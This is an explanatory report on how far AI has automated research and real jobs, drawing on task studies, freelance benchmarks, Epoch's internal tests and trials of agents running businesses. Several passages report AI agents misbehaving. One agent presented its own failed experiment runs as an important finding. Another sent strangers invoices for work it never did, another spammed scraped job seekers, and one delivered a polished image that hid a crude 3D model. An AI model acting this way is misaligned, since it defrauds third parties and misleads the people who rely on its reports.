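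If such acceleration compounds, extrapolation implies that many steps of progress could happen in a short time. Suppose one step takes 12 months and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The next steps take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, so any number of them would fit within one more year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a naive extrapolation of this general kind to arrive at superintelligence within a year, provided the acceleration compounds.

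More and better research labour helps only as long as there are enough chips to run the experiments, and AI can't build chip factories as quickly as it writes code. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI has already brought a roughly twofold speed-up without being held back by a shortage of computing. He takes this as evidence against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow progress later. He has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that runaway progress will follow.

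METR will also find it increasingly hard to measure the trend as tasks get longer. Timing four experts on a year-long task takes four person-years of skilled work and yields one point on the graph, and by then several generations of models have been replaced. Nobody will collect human times for tasks as long as a chief executive's five-year decisions.

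## Studies of AI on real jobs

Time horizons are measured mostly on tasks that a program can mark. Most work can't be marked that way, so researchers ask experienced people whether they would accept the result. Some of these studies use single written tasks, others use whole freelance projects, and a few put AI agents in charge of real businesses. AI generally does worse in studies that come closer to testing a whole job.

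### Thousands of tasks across the economy

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked how AI's ability at work grows. It could grow in "crashing waves", jumping from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at one narrow group of tasks after another, or like a "rising tide", getting somewhat better at nearly everything at once.

The researchers, most of them at MIT, started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and it selected 62.6% of the 18,786 tasks. They then used GPT-5 to turn each selected task into concrete assignments of about 150 words, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation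 rated the answers without being told that AI had written them. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

On the scale of 1 to 9, a 7 meant the answer was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Across all the models, 60% of answers got at least a 7, 49.7% at least an 8, and 27% a 9.

Task length made little difference. The middle column of the table gives success rates (a score of 7 or more) from the researchers' fitted curve. The last column is an illustration that starts from the same rate at one hour but falls as steeply as the curve Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data on software and research tasks.

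| Time a person needs | Fitted to the ratings | With METR's steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

With the flat slope, AI is middling at tasks of every length, so a better model improves on all of them together. If the slope were steep, AI would be good at short tasks and bad at long ones, and progress would move the boundary between them. The gains between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025 fit the flat slope. The best models went from about 60% to over 70% on tasks that take people an hour and a half, and gained 8 to 10 percentage points a year at other lengths too. With a few exceptions, newer models also improved by similar amounts in different job families.

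The same data give a doubling time of 2.7 months for the length of task AI can do. Comparing this with METR's slower trend is misleading, because on such a flat curve doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about 2 percentage points. An improvement of 2 points therefore doubles the length at which AI reaches a given success rate, whereas on the steep curve this would take about 8 points. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself.

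Errors in people's reported times would flatten the curve, but a typical error would have to be more than a factor of five to explain the difference from METR's results. The kind of task is a more likely cause, because a single bug may make a program fail completely, whereas a memo may still be acceptable with one weak paragraph.

### What a steady rise says about the argument

Premises 1 and 2 predict a broad, steady rise. If machines' general competence is growing and much of that growth applies to every job, success rates should rise in law, sales and engineering at about the same time. If success rates had stayed flat in half the job families and risen sharply in the others, the study would have been strong evidence against the argument.

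But the same pattern would also appear in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where companies improve their models at each occupation separately.

Averaging can also make sudden jumps look like steady progress. If there are ten tasks, and each year AI goes from never managing to always managing one more of them, the average rises by a steady 10 percentage points a year, even though each worker sees a sudden change. Each task in the MIT study received about ten ratings at most, spread over models of different ages, which is too few to follow any one task over time. The flat curve shows that surges don't happen in order of task length, and the results for job families show that they don't happen in one broad field at a time. AI could still be improving suddenly at particular tasks.

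If recent progress continues, the researchers expect AI to complete most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, since computing power may not keep growing as fast. But the newest model they tested is from August 2025, so the study doesn't include more than a year of recent progress.

A more lasting limitation is that every assignment contained all the information needed to complete it and asked only for a written answer. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, at 69%, and legal work the lowest, at 49.8%. AI is fairly good at the writing that repairers do, but writing is a small part of their job, so these results don't show that AI is closer to replacing boiler repairers than lawyers.

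### Professional deliverables

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task requires a finished product, such as a report or a set of slides. Graders compare a model's product with an expert's without knowing which is which.

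The best models of 2025 were approaching the experts' quality, and scores had been rising at a roughly steady rate. Models also did better when the task came with more context, so a lack of context may be what holds them back in an office.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published at almost the same time, gave a very different impression. It collected 240 projects, most of them work that freelancers had already done for paying clients, such as animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents were given the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept their work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

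When MIT announced its study of work tasks in April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) mentioned that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That figure was soon out of date. The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with figures from Anthropic's comparisons that the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

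| Agent | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The best failure rate therefore fell from 97.5% to under 59% in about a year. Better harnesses account for some of this. From GPT-5.5 onwards, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it was satisfied. But GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had this kind of help, and their scores still ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%, so the model matters a great deal. (Fable 5 also had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run.)

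In the MIT study, AI's success rate fell slightly as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. Agents finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to which projects of this kind AI can complete.

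GDPval and the Remote Labor Index produced very different results in 2025, largely because they cover different work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as types that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their Remote Labor Index includes more design, video and architecture projects, where an agent has to operate graphical software and judge the result by eye. General models have also been weakest at visual and spatial tasks in other tests.

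Someone also has to check the work, and an employer who relies on AI to do so could end up paying for bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older agents matched that of human evaluators. On newer models, it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

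Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not show that AI can automate a profession, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with people, so their index does not test whether AI can handle a client who changes his mind halfway through. They also left out projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

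### Trying to automate one's own office

Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Each task has a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet, and Epoch could hand the task over to a model that met all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

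A colleague would have sent all of that work back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart with too much information. The models did better at clearly defined work, like coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

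Epoch's threshold shows how a steady rise in quality can look like a sudden change to an employer. If a model goes from meeting 65% of the requirements to 95%, somebody still has to review and repair everything it produces, but at 100% nobody has to. Making basic charts has already met this threshold. Fable 5.1 made acceptable ones on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

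In November, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). They included the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, but none met the standard for an employee. A model can therefore have the highest measured general capability and still fall short at the particular jobs of a small research organisation.

### Faster programmers and finished software

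AI has advanced further in programming than in any other profession, and programming also provides the clearest measurements of the gap between doing tasks and doing a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was apparently sound.

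Code is only one part of a product, however. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A calculation shows how both figures could be true. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent on coding and 64 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180%, it takes 13 hours instead of 36. The release then takes 77 hours, so the same team can make about 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could make only 56% more. The real split between coding and other work may differ, and some of the extra code may have gone into making each release larger, but when only one part of a job gets faster, the other parts soon limit the gain.

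Better models can still save a lot of time within a task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains models. METR randomly assigned which model they used. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single, well-defined task, so it is weak evidence of how much faster a whole research project would go.

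Clients' behaviour also suggests that the work around a task doesn't simply disappear when the task gets cheaper. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which presents joint research with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

### Agents that run businesses

The trials nearest to the chief executive's job put an agent in charge of a small company. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in the real world, published the largest such comparison in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five businesses with $1,000 apiece. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), every business had a bank account, a debit card, email, web hosting and a way to take payments, and the agents could create further agents. They had to think of something that a customer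 couldn't get by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours. They had to work without human help and could not approach strangers unasked.

All 15 businesses lost money. *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the page of the organisers, Andon Labs, lists each result, and the table summarises them.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
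| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra won by doing very little, spending only $65 per business on advertising. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), the organisers said Astra had concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be most profitable. Claude found customers for four of its five businesses but spent more than it earned. Its worst loss, $503, came from a same-day funeral programme service that made two sales.

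The headline result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few people could found a company and make a profit in 77 hours either. Ranking by short-term profit also rewards any contestant that does not invest, so the ranking is almost no evidence of which model would run a company best. The more informative result is that the agents set up websites, products and payments within days but then found hardly any buyers.

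Earlier trials ran into the same obstacle. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours and was told to grow it as much as possible. Its engineering impressed the organisers, but it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

The company then gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that none earned anything. One agent, running Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had not done. Another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a web forum and spammed them. Almost all the agents put themselves to sleep for most of the trial, one of them for over 40 hours straight. The organisers voided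 the invoices, but a human manager who behaved like this would be dismissed and possibly prosecuted, even if she did other parts of the job well.

In a longer trial, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm in April 2026, with people serving the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona started well, arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff, opening accounts with wholesalers and getting a permit for outdoor seating. Then it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, tinned tomatoes that no dish used, and too much bread on some days and none on others. By May it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000, some of it on setting up, and taken $5,700 in sales. One of the organisers thought the ordering mistakes happened because past orders no longer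 fitted in the text the model could hold.

The best counter-evidence comes from the same company's smallest business. Its office vending agent started poorly, but co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he didn't think people could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and the improvement may owe as much to newer models and better tools as to experience. His claim is still plausible, because running a vending business means making the same few decisions repeatedly and soon seeing whether they were right, so the agent's developers can find each weakness and fix it. A chief executive's largest decisions offer no such feedback, and a trial of a few days can't test whether an agent makes them well.

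### What success at tasks leaves out

These studies suggest that a job requires four things that a test of tasks usually either supplies or ignores: context, learning over time, reliability and dealing with people. Better generalisation would help with all four, but with some much more than others.

Better generalisation would help least with missing context. In the MIT study, the prompt contained every fact the model needed. At work, the facts are in old emails, files the system has no permission to open, and colleagues' memories. A model that generalises better can make more of incomplete information and ask better questions, but it can't deduce what a customer agreed to on the telephone; somebody has to tell it or give it access to the information. Mertens and colleagues note that supplying the information may be difficult, expensive or against regulations, so their results describe what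 AI could do rather than what firms will use it for.

Better generalisation would help most with learning on the job, because learning a firm's ways from a few cases is generalisation. A new designer at Epoch can see from some old charts that the house style is to leave things out, but Fable 5.1 missed this after seeing many examples. Storing what an agent has learned is a separate problem. Mona could presumably have worked out how much bread a café needs, but the record of earlier orders was gone. A harness that keeps better notes can solve much of this storage problem with the same model, as it did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

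An AI's reliability depends partly on how many of its own mistakes it corrects. If an AI completes 97% of its tasks acceptably, the top of the range that Mertens and colleagues project for 2030, and its failures are independent, it will get through a day of 20 tasks without a failure 54% of the time. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten failures before anybody sees them, the share of days without an uncorrected failure rises to 94%, even though it is no better at the tasks themselves. People keep jobs despite making mistakes partly because they catch so many of them. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, which is why adding a critic helped.

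Better generalisation would remove failures on unfamiliar cases and might also help a model judge its own work better. It would do less to prevent occasional slips on tasks the model normally gets right. These slips made up about half of the shortfall in consistency that Kelly and colleagues measured, and more checking may be needed to catch them.

Dealing with people is partly a skill that should improve with general competence. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters once talked a vending agent into giving away its whole stock. A system that understood people better would be harder to fool. Persuading a stranger to buy from a three-day-old company also takes skill, but a human founder can draw on former colleagues, a reputation, and friends who will try the product out of kindness, none of which a model gets from training.

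Some jobs also involve physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that language models or robots can already do some version of about 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time, though robots can do most of theirs only in limited settings. The remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack. For much of the other work, price is a larger obstacle than ability. Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A more capable model could control a robot better, but it would not by itself make the motors cheaper.

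Premise 4 of the argument about jobs, that general competence supplies everything any job depends on, is therefore false as stated. An owner can provide most of what is missing, so these gaps affect when and at what price a machine can take over a job more than whether it ever can. Trust is harder to provide. If a company's investors and largest customers insist on dealing with a person, a machine that makes better decisions than the chief executive will still be worse at that part of her job unless they change their minds.
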